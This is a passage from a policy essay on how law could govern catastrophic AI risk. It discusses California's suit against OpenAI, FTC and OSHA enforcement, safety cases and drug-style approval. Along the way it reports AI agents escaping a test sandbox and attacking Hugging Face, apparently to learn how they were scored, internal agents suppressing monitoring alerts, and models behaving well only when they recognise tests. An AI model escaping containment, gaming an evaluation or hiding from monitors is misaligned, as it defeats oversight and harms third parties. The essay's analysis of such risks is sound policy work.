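In reply, OpenAI told reporters that the suit "appears to single out" the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. After *The T.J. Hooper*, this would be a weak defence if the whole industry had neglected an obvious precaution, and it may have. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test.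 According to KPBS, OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But OpenAI's reply would be much stronger if no one could have prevented the remaining escapes.

A useful ruling could take a long time. In a well-known California nuisance case, local governments sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead paint in old houses. An appeals court largely upheld the judgment against three companies in 2017, and they settled for $305 million in 2019. An early appeal on whether nuisance law covers AI testing would be quicker, but it would not settle how much testing or monitoring was enough.

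The lead paint companies were liable because they promoted paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta likewise alleges that OpenAI developed its models "knowingly" without adequate safeguards. If he wins on that basis, other developers will learn that they must not ignore risks they already know about, but they will learn less about which risks they should look for. A ruling that relied on OpenAI's breach of its own policies could even encourage competitors to write less demanding ones.

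California will probably learn a great deal about OpenAI's testing even if no judge decides the case, because it can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. By mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the state's allegations. Like many state cases against large companies, the lawsuit may end in an order agreed to by both sides, which would bind only OpenAI.

### Inquiries without a judge

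The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Singh reports that a senior official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. The Commission can act against a practice as "unfair" if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This is another test that weighs harms against benefits and can apply before any harm happens. But an inquiry produces no ruling by itself, and most of the agency's data security cases have settled. Iowa's attorney general is also leading a group of 15 states seeking information about the Hugging Face attack.

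The Australian intrusion could lead to a more informative decision, because Australian judges often publish detailed reasons even when the parties have agreed on a penalty. In October 2025, the Federal Court ordered a pathology company, Australian Clinical Labs, to pay A$5.8 million after hackers stole patients' records, and explained why the company's security had fallen short of "reasonable steps". But that company had failed to keep intruders out, and a court would need different reasoning for a developer whose own software broke in. An Australian judgment could also persuade California courts but would not bind them.

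### How far a ruling would reach

The intrusions will affect later cases even if every current one settles. TEPCO's executives could argue that the tsunami forecast was speculative because nothing like it had happened to their plant, but a developer whose agents escape next year will find that argument much harder to make. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). US courts also let plaintiffs use earlier accidents to show that a defendant knew of a danger, as long as the accidents were similar enough.

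Whether the intrusions were similar enough to a later disaster would depend on the disaster. Bonta warns in his complaint of attacks on power grids and hospitals, which agents could carry out after a similar escape. He also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". But many people's worst fears about AI, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon from a public chatbot, involve no escape.

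| Possible disaster | What a ruling on the Hugging Face attack might settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test and shut down hospitals | How a developer must isolate and watch agents during tests | How much stronger the precautions must be for a more capable model |
| A foreign government steals a model's weights | Perhaps that a developer must investigate signs of unusual activity | What security would stop such an attacker |
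| Someone uses a public model to make a biological weapon | Very little, because the developer released the model deliberately | Which tests and filters the developer needed before release |

A ruling would be most useful for the first disaster in the table, because the precautions are nearly the same whether the agents attack a software company or a hospital. A judge could require a developer to cut off internet access or stop a test when agents behave strangely, and would not need to estimate how many people the next escape might kill. For the biological weapon, a lawyer would have to apply a ruling about failing to contain a model to a decision to publish one, and a judge could easily say that the two have nothing in common.

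A ruling on a small intrusion could also mislead developers. In a case about stolen credentials, a judge might reasonably find that a week of extra security work was enough. A later court could do harm by applying that standard to a model that could disable a power grid. It could instead distinguish the earlier case, but until it did, developers would have a ruling that appeared to approve a week's work.

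Weil's proposal for punitive damages also depends on smaller accidents like these intrusions. But punitive damages require a victim who claims compensation, and California and LASST are mainly asking for court orders. The penalties California seeks are set by a fixed statutory scale.

### Whether near misses resemble disasters

In 1931, the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. If serious and harmless accidents had the same causes, a company could avoid the serious ones by studying the harmless ones.

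Minor accidents, such as slips on stairs, often have different causes from catastrophes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refining processes were safe. Lawsuits over chatbots' advice may be a similarly poor guide to the risk of catastrophe.

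But a near miss can also closely resemble a later disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and survived undamaged. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open in the same way at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators there made a similar mistake, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission found in 1979 that engineers at the company that supplied both reactors had called for clearer instructions after the 1977 incident, but that the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. A lawsuit over Davis-Besse would hardly have got past its first hearings by then.

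The Hugging Face attack looks more like Davis-Besse than like a fall on the stairs. A leaky sandbox, missed warnings and days of delay in noticing the intrusion would be just as dangerous in an attack on a hospital network. But METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scoring them, whereas an AI system trying to avoid shutdown might stay hidden for months. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later the company published research suggesting that models become harder to supervise as they improve.

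The known incidents are not a random sample either. They came to light because a victim noticed something or a company went back through its records. The figure of 80 is higher than both the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly and the number outside researchers had found, according to KPBS. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Courts will see an even narrower selection, mostly attacks on outsiders who could identify the developer. An escape that damaged only the developer's own systems might teach engineers more, but it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

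Near misses also provide only part of the probability that a judge would need for the Hand formula. The chance of a catastrophe from escaped agents is roughly the number of escapes multiplied by the chance that any one of them becomes catastrophic. The 2026 incidents give some idea of the number of escapes but very little evidence of how likely each one was to become catastrophic. Even if that chance were 1 per cent per escape, there would be about a 45 per cent chance that 80 escapes would pass without a catastrophe.

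As an invented example, suppose agents escape 80 times a year, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a better sandbox costing $500 million a year would halve the number of escapes. If one escape in 100,000 became catastrophic, the sandbox would prevent $40 million of expected harm a year. If one in 1,000 did, it would prevent $4 billion. A developer that refused to buy the sandbox would be acting reasonably in the first case and negligently in the second, but the judge would most likely have the same evidence in both, a long list of escapes and no catastrophe.

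## Standards applied before harm occurs

A negligence suit has to wait for an injury, but an official can judge whether a company is careful enough before anyone is hurt. If officials do this regularly, their decisions can clarify what a general duty of care requires, even without accidents. The rarity of catastrophes would then be a strong objection to relying on victims to sue, but a much weaker one to using standards.

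Applying case-by-case standards before harm occurs is roughly how three existing systems work. The US Federal Trade Commission settles data-security cases with companies, and American workplace inspectors enforce a general duty to remove serious hazards. British regulators review safety cases, which are documented arguments that a particular installation or system is safe enough for a particular use.

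### Data security by settlement

The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and since the late 1990s it has used this power against companies that protect personal data poorly. Its staff hear of a problem from consumers, the press or the company itself, and investigate in private. If they have reason to believe that the company broke the law, they draft a complaint describing the alleged violations and an order setting out what the company must do. The company can contest the charges before an administrative judge or a federal court, or sign a consent order without admitting liability. If the company signs, the Commission takes public comments for 30 days before making the order final.

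Companies rarely contest the Federal Trade Commission's privacy complaints. For their 2014 article *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, the law professors Solove and Hartzog reviewed 154 complaints and found that all but six had settled. Only one privacy case had led to a judicial opinion. They argue that the settlements nevertheless work much like case law. The Commission publishes its complaints and orders and rarely departs from earlier ones, and privacy lawyers study each new one to advise their clients. Many state consumer laws also direct courts to the Commission's interpretations.

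Over about fifteen years, the complaints had identified many bad practices, such as storing sensitive data without encryption, ignoring known vulnerabilities, keeping data for no reason, failing to train employees and skipping cheap, common protections. They had made the standard of "reasonable" security much more specific, although neither Congress nor the agency had written a general rule. The agency had little choice but to work case by case, because Congress had made the procedure for writing rules on unfair practices so burdensome that by 2010 the agency had not used it for 32 years.

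But a company cannot learn from a list of bad practices how much security is enough. David Vladeck, a former director of the agency's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff would not bring a close case, and would leave a company alone if there was an argument that its security was reasonable. The settlements therefore identify obvious failures and give little guidance on borderline ones. Developers might likewise learn from a settlement with OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack that they have to investigate when their agents behave strangely, but not how many months they need to test a new model.

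Some critics doubt that FTC settlements amount to common law. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"*, argues that the Commission's procedure differs so much from ordinary litigation that it probably produces different law. A company may settle to avoid bad publicity even if it could have won, and no judge then tests the agency's theory. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, called the case-by-case method a failure and asked for formal guidelines. They were writing about unfair competition, but their criticism carried some weight because Wright was an FTC commissioner.

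LabMD, a small medical testing company in Atlanta, was one of the few that fought. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the details of about 9,300 patients. The Commission filed a complaint in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed it because the agency had not proved that the lapse had caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. The Commission, which hears appeals from its own judges, disagreed. According to Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC*, it held that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely.

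That reading would suit catastrophic risks from AI very well, but it may not survive in court. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the Commission's order and doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. The court's final decision in 2018 left the question open. As Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific* explains, the judges assumed that LabMD's carelessness had been unfair and struck down the order on other grounds.

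The FTC's order required LabMD to assess its risks, design "reasonable" safeguards and oversee its vendors, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order, Does Not Challenge FTC Authority*. The Eleventh Circuit objected that the order prohibited nothing and made the company overhaul its whole data-security programme to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", according to Justia's summary of *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The judges thought the Commission had taken its standard from negligence law, according to *FTC Rebuked in LabMD Case*.

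A company that breaches a Commission order has to pay a penalty for each violation. In a single hearing, a court enforcing LabMD's order would have had to decide what reasonable security meant and punish the company for guessing wrong. Under the ruling, the agency can still find that a company's past conduct was unreasonable, but it must say more exactly what the company has to do next. The Commission responded by writing more specific orders. In 2020 the head of its consumer protection bureau said that new orders called for particular safeguards, such as encryption and access controls, and cited the LabMD decision as one reason.

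Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many data breaches FTC settlements have prevented. The FTC cannot normally fine a company for a first unfair practice, and most of the companies Solove and Hartzog studied paid nothing. More than half of the orders lasted twenty years, often with regular independent assessments, which companies seem to dread. But Facebook was under such an order from 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. Hoofnagle, Hartzog and Solove noted in *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge* (2019) that some critics thought even that was very small compared with its profits. Dishman (2021), in *Settling Data Protection Law*, still considers the settlements vital because Congress has not passed a comprehensive data protection law.

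### The general duty to remove workplace hazards

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires US employers to rid their workplaces of "recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring people, or are likely to. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has written detailed rules for many dangers, including hazardous chemical processes, and uses this general duty clause where no rule applies. OSHA can cite an employer for violating a rule or the clause before anyone gets hurt.

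To uphold a citation under the general duty clause of the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, the government has to prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or substantially reduced it. The evidence often consists of industry codes, equipment manuals and the employer's own memos, so what the standard requires depends mostly on what people in the industry already know. An AI developer that had published a policy on dangerous capabilities could hardly deny that it recognised the hazard, but a danger nobody had thought of would fall outside the clause.

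The word "likely" has caused less trouble in workplace safety law than in the LabMD case. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that hears employers' appeals, asks whether an accident would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened. The accident does not have to be probable. A similar duty on AI developers could therefore cover a one-in-10,000 chance of mass death, which might fall outside a duty that used the Eleventh Circuit's reading of "likely".

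Employers have 15 working days to contest a citation. An administrative judge hears the case, and either side can then ask the Review Commission and a federal appeals court to review the decision. All three publish their reasons, so other employers can learn things from a contested case that they cannot learn from a settlement. In *National Realty v. OSHRC* (1973), a foreman had died riding on the running board of a loader, against company policy. The appeals court threw out the citation because the government had not said what more the company should have done to enforce that policy. As in the LabMD case 45 years later, officials could apply a general duty only if they named a precaution.

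Enforcing a general safety standard can be hard even when the danger is familiar. In August 2012 a temporary worker collapsed on his first day on an Ohio roofing job and later died of heat stroke. OSHA cited the employer under the general duty clause, but in 2019 the Review Commission rejected the citation, finding that the government had proved neither the hazard nor a feasible way to reduce it. OSHA proposed a specific rule on heat in 2024. By then the Review Commission had lost its quorum, which kept it from deciding appeals for more than two years.

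The evidence on results is better for workplace safety than for data security, though it concerns inspections in general. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar ones it had not. Their 2012 study in *Science* found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent, with no detectable loss of jobs. They could measure these effects because workplace injuries are common, so the same study would not work for disasters that hardly ever happen.

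The heat and loader cases both began with a death, although the law did not require one. OSHA has far too few inspectors to visit most workplaces, so it gives priority to those where someone has died or complained. Without inspections, a duty that applies before harm occurs can end up being enforced only afterward. This should be easier to avoid with frontier AI because a small team could visit every major developer several times a year. Penalties would need to be higher, however, since OSHA's maximum for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025.

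### Reasonable practicability and Piper Alpha

British safety law relies much more heavily on a general duty, usually that employers must ensure safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading explanation of that phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road fell on him. Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. He added that the owner must make this calculation before the accident.

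The test resembles the Hand formula but gives more weight to safety. Under that formula, the developer in the earlier example could skip $5 million of testing that would prevent $2 million of expected harm. In Britain, it could skip the testing only if it showed that spending 2.5 times the expected harm was grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive, the main British safety regulator, has never set a fixed ratio. But in evidence to a public inquiry into a nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and up to 10 for high risks to the public. By those factors, the developer would probably have to do the testing.

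*Edwards* was a suit over a death, but the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets inspectors enforce the duty even when no one has died. They can order an employer to improve a process or stop it at once, and they can prosecute. The employer then has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. In a 1993 case against the Science Museum in London, inspectors had found the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease in the museum's cooling system. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecution did not have to show that the bacteria had reached anyone, because exposing the public to a possibility of danger was enough.

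The offshore oil industry came under a more demanding safety standard after a disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked out and exploded, and 167 people died. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections superficial and thought detailed regulations had encouraged companies to comply with the rules instead of looking for hazards.

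Following Lord Cullen's recommendations, regulations introduced in 1992 required every offshore operator to write a safety case. The operator identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, explains how it has assessed them and shows that its precautions meet the legal standard. Specialist inspectors question the case, and the platform may not operate until the regulator accepts it. Inspectors then check whether the crew does what the document describes. The operator must revise the case after significant changes and review it at least every five years.

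Under a safety case regime, the company uses engineering analysis to propose what "reasonably practicable" means for its own platform, and the regulator can reject the proposal. The regulator publishes the principles its inspectors use, but the safety cases themselves generally stay private. Other operators learn more from guidance and industry standards than from individual decisions.

No disaster on that scale has happened on a British platform since, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If the yearly chance had stayed at one in 20, there would still be about a 14 per cent chance of no other such disaster between 1988 and 2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

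A bad safety case may also be worse than none. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case was only a few years old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for thirty years. An AI company that has never had a catastrophe would be tempted to reason the same way.

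### A safety case for a frontier model

Buhl and colleagues sketch what a developer might submit before releasing a model. They emphasise that the sketch is an illustration and might not be good enough even for current systems.

| Part of the case | What the developer has to set out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system and the conditions in which it will operate | Anyone can use the model online but nobody can download it, and the case expires after a set amount of improvement |
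| Objective | What "safe enough" means | The chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million a year |
| Argument | Why the objective follows from the facts | The model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries |
| Evidence | What supports each step of the argument | Tests of dangerous capabilities, expert advice on where to set the limits, reports from outside testers |

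A safety case requires the developer to explain why its test results show that the model is safe, whereas a developer could pass every test in a rulebook without explaining this. The reviewer treats the model as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument. Reviewers can also challenge specific claims in that argument. For instance, an outside expert might accept the test results but argue that a biologist with a weaker model and better software could do just as much damage.

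Current tests could not come close to showing that the objective in the table has been met. Suppose testers try 10,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. If the true success rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), so the tests cannot confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, the model would give dangerous help about 300 times in a year with a million similar requests. The developer would also need to know how often that help leads to mass death, and there are no data on that.

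Buhl and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or other trustworthy AI systems have vouched for it. They expected early safety cases to rely on inability, which developers already knew roughly how to test, and warned that this argument would stop working as models improved. That may already have happened for hacking, since OpenAI could hardly argue that its best models are incapable of it after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

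The other three arguments have much less support. OpenAI's internal agents can suppress monitoring alerts, which is a serious problem for any argument based on safeguards. An untrustworthy model might behave well in tests because it recognises them. An argument that relies on another AI system's judgment needs evidence that the second system is trustworthy, so it may only shift the problem to that system. Researchers are trying to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, but in 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought it unclear whether this would produce robust evidence.

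Academic researchers and the UK's AI Safety Institute have promoted safety cases for frontier AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind had taken an interest by 2024. Buhl and colleagues want developers to commit not to release any future generation of models until a safety case has passed internal review. They are more cautious about requiring safety cases by law, advising governments to consider it once basic methods exist and the regulator can review the cases competently. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks signatories for a similar justification. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation in September 2026, though such a law need not include safety cases.

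### Approval before release

If a regulator had to accept a safety case before a developer could release a model, the system would resemble how governments treat new medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation and use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their template. A firm has to carry out tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. The power to refuse gives firms a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and a firm with other products on the way has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

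The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market through a case-by-case judgment under a vague standard. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law required evidence that a drug was safe but did not define "safe". Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, kept finding the evidence inadequate, and after reading reports of nerve damage she asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. No rule required her to look for birth defects, and she had not predicted them. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American.

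Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this approach would transfer easily to AI. A medicine stays the same after approval, but developers and users can modify a model after its release in ways that change its dangers. Unlike an unsuccessful drug left on a shelf, an unreleased model could also cause harm, because thieves could steal it or it could escape, as OpenAI's agents did from a test. A regulator that examined models only before release would be too late to prevent these harms, so it might also have to approve large training runs or the data centres that host them.

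Drug regulators know what to look for. Doctors have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, and companies can try a drug on enough patients to estimate how often it causes such damage. Catastrophic AI risks have no established indicators and no large samples, so testers can only try scenarios that someone has imagined. US regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but they did not consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Enforcement is also a problem, even with heavily supervised drug companies. One study found that five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.

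Carpenter and Ezell think approval regulation is possible despite these obstacles. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could probably alert a regulator, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. They also think regulators can learn as they go. A 1906 law let the US government remove dangerous drugs from the market but not block them before sale. The government gained the power to review drugs' safety beforehand in 1938 and their effectiveness in 1962, while scientists were developing better trials. European drug regulation also became stricter over time, so countries did not compete to have the weakest rules.

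The 1938 US drug law followed the deaths of more than 100 Americans from a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and the 1962 law followed birth defects caused by thalidomide. If AI regulation developed in the same way, it would, like precedent, depend on survivable disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe risks could create conditions that are hard to escape, which would leave no time for gradual learning.

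Buhl and colleagues respond to the lack of evidence by arguing that a developer should not release a very dangerous system unless someone can make a convincing case that it is safe. This is a good answer if the regulator can tell which systems are that dangerous. Otherwise, applying the rule strictly would also block harmless models, because no developer could prove that any model's yearly risk is as low as one in 10 million. The regulator would have to choose a less demanding standard, and that choice would matter more than almost anything in the statute.

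### Expertise, secrecy, capture and unequal treatment

All of these systems depend on officials who can judge technical claims. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The Federal Trade Commission's privacy division had about 45 people when Solove and Hartzog wrote. An AI regulator would need far fewer examiners than bank regulators do because it would oversee only a handful of companies, but those companies can offer the same experts much higher salaries. Buhl and colleagues suggest paying more than government normally does and bringing in outside reviewers, some of them assigned to argue that the model is unsafe. They would let a new body start by giving advice and gain the power to block releases later.

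Confidentiality is harder to solve. A safety case for a frontier model would probably describe trade secrets, security measures and perhaps ways to misuse the model, so the regulator could not publish it in full. If the regulator published nothing, its decisions would guide only the company involved, and outsiders could not tell whether it was doing its job. It could publish its general principles for reviewing cases and its reasons for each decision, without the dangerous details. But if those explanations omitted the test scores and the reasons for accepting them, competitors might learn about as little from them as from a settlement that listed only obvious failures.

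Officials who work closely with a few companies may also come to share their views. Before Piper Alpha, the Department of Energy was responsible both for offshore safety and for encouraging oil production, and the government moved safety to the Health and Safety Executive on Cullen's advice. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Industry can influence written rules too. Buhl and colleagues observe that lobbyists may find it easier to influence the drafting of a rule than the review of individual cases, although a reviewer has more opportunities to do favours unnoticed.

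Case-by-case review can also treat similar companies differently. Solove and Hartzog mention the risk that the Federal Trade Commission could pressure a small company with little money into a settlement, then use that settlement against larger ones. They doubt it has done so, since it has pursued Google, Facebook and Microsoft. An AI regulator might demand six months of testing from one developer and accept two from its main rival, at a cost of billions to the first. If both safety cases were secret, the first developer could not show that it was treated worse. An appeal body with access to both files would help, as the Review Commission does for workplace citations, if governments kept it staffed.

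Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to discover which precautions work, then write rules requiring them for later models of similar capability. These rules would treat developers more equally and let them learn something from decisions about other developers that they could not read. But the newest models would always lack such rules, and they are probably the models for which judgments are hardest and mistakes have the worst consequences.

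## The argument that fixed rules cannot anticipate new capabilities

Whoever writes a rule about frontier AI knows only what existing models can do, but the rule will also apply to later models that may be able to do much more. The argument against fixed rules starts from that gap:

1. A prescriptive rule has to name a hazard, a precaution or a test before anyone acts.
2. New capabilities will bring hazards that nobody named.
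3. Rules change more slowly than models do.
4. A developer that obeys an outdated rule may take less care than it would have taken without one.
5. So lawmakers should impose a general duty and leave the details to whoever applies it.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the most careful version of this argument in *From Principles to Rules*. They want governments to start with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure", and to have regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers comply. More specific rules would follow as knowledge improved. They assume, among other things, that people still understand the risks poorly, that developers are best placed to improve safety methods, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might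 reasonably want more rules.

Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more broadly in *Rules for Robots* that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand the problem. He wants evidence that a problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. Nobody can supply much evidence of either for a catastrophe that has never happened.

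The conclusion needs one more premise, which is that a general duty would cope better with the same surprises.

### A list of dangerous chemicals

American chemical plants have worked under a rule of this kind for more than thirty years. In 1984 a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short time. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, feared a similar disaster and issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. Although it is called a standard, it is partly a rule, because a list of 137 chemicals and a general category for flammable ones determine which processes it covers. Owners of those processes must run a safety programme with 14 elements, but they have considerable freedom in how they do it.

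Only 38 of the 137 entries were on the list because the chemical was highly reactive, meaning it could explode or decompose violently. OSHA took these from a 1975 National Fire Protection Association table that rated chemicals from 0 to 4 for instability to inform firefighters of the hazard. OSHA listed those rated 3 or 4.

*Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, covers 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions between 1980 and mid-2001. The accidents killed 108 people. Half of them involved chemicals that the 1992 rule did not cover and 30 per cent involved chemicals that it did, while the rest could not be classified from the records. About 10 per cent involved a chemical rated 3 or 4, while almost 60 per cent involved chemicals that the association had rated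 0 or had not rated. Trade unions had proposed adding every chemical rated 1 or 2 to the rule, but even that would have covered fewer than half of the accidents.

The list worked badly because a chemical's danger often depends on what it is mixed with, how hot it is and how much there is. In 2001, workers at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia sent waste polymer to a tank, where the outer layer cooled, hardened and blocked the vents. The molten core kept decomposing and producing gas. When workers tried to open the tank, it burst and killed three of them. The CSB concluded that no list of individual chemicals could deal adequately with hazards like this.

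This is good evidence that a rule can name the wrong thing, but poor evidence that the hazards were new. More than 90 per cent of the accidents involved dangers that chemists had already described in public literature. Investigators had information about causes for 37 of the accidents. They attributed only one of these to a previously unknown hazard, while inadequate efforts to identify or evaluate hazards contributed to more than 60 per cent.

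### T2 Laboratories and West, Texas

The explosion at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, is a better example of a hazard that a list would have missed. T2 made MCMT, a petrol additive, using a method based mainly on patents from the late 1950s and early 1960s. On 19 December 2007, operators making the company's 175th batch reported a cooling problem, according to ISHN's *Owners' engineering educational gap contributed to 2007 fatal explosion and fire*. The reaction ran out of control and burst the reactor. The contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT, according to AIChE's *Explosion at T2 Laboratories*. Four people died and 32 were injured, according to the title page of the CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

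The CSB found no published information about the reactive hazards of making MCMT, according to ioMosaic's *Uncover Unknown Hazards with Experimental Hazard Evaluation* (2025). T2's two owners had degrees in chemistry and chemical engineering, but Claims Journal (2009) reports that they probably did not know the reaction could run away. A regulator compiling a list in 1992 could have read everything in print without learning of the danger.

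But the hazard was not hard to discover. The CSB worked out the likely cause by testing T2's recipe, and ISHN reports that T2 had already had several near misses. A rule requiring companies to test any new reaction for runaway heating before running it in bulk would have covered T2's process without mentioning MCMT. Industry guidelines already recommended such testing where the literature had gaps.

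The explosion in West, a small town in Texas, involved a hazard that everyone in the business should have known about. On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot set off a store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. A ship carrying the same chemical had exploded in Texas City in 1947, killing almost 600. Yet ammonium nitrate was on neither OSHA's list nor a similar one kept by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

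The depot also stored ammonia, which was on both lists. OSHA's rule still did not cover it, because the rule exempted retailers, and OSHA counted fertiliser dealers that sold mainly to farmers as retailers. The EPA's rule did apply, so the company had filed a plan for an ammonia leak.

The EPA had fined the company in 2006 over failings in its ammonia plan, which suggests that the company wouldn't have done much more about the chemical that blew up even if it hadn't had to plan for ammonia.

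Whether an outdated rule makes people less careful depends on how careful they would otherwise be. Suppose a hypothetical developer would spend $10 million looking for new dangers in its next model, but a rule makes it spend $6 million on an obsolete test. If its safety budget is fixed, only $4 million is left for the useful search, and the rule has done harm. If the developer would have spent only $1 million on the search, the rule can displace at most that much. The argument that outdated rules displace care is therefore strongest for the most careful companies, and weakest for those that have little reason to take care because they could never pay for a catastrophe.

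### Three decades of delay

Neither the T2 explosion nor the one in West led OSHA to extend its list, although people had been asking it to since 1995.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1992 | OSHA issues the rule, using a table of reactive chemicals from 1975 |
| 1995 | An explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey kills five workers, and six unions then ask for an emergency revision |
| 1997 | OSHA and the EPA jointly recommend considering more reactive chemicals |
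| 2001 | OSHA plans in May to reconsider the issue and drops it in December |
| 2002 | The CSB asks OSHA to extend the rule to combinations of chemicals and to the conditions in which companies use them |
| 2013 | Eight months after West, OSHA asks the public for information on possible changes |
| 2021 | OSHA is still evaluating changes |

In the years after the 2002 request, the CSB said it was "disappointed" that OSHA had given no date for a decision, according to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board irate at OSHA*. The entries for 2013 and 2021 come from the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. In 2021 the board's accident reports still listed the coverage of reactive hazards as a safety issue. One of them was *Chemical Reaction, Hydrogen Release, Explosion, and Fire at AB Specialty Silicones* (2021), on a 2019 explosion that killed four workers in Illinois.

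OSHA is slow to issue most rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the 58 significant safety and health standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. Its 2012 report, *Workplace Safety and Health*, found that they took more than seven years on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. It attributed the delay to the many procedural steps, demanding court review of OSHA's rules, and changing priorities. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but as of 2012 it had not done so for nearly thirty years.

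As a rough illustration, suppose that a new kind of dangerous capability appeared in AI models every two years and that adding each one to the rules took seven years. On average, the rules would omit 3.5 of these capabilities at any time (7 ÷ 2). If each update took one year, the average would fall to 0.5.

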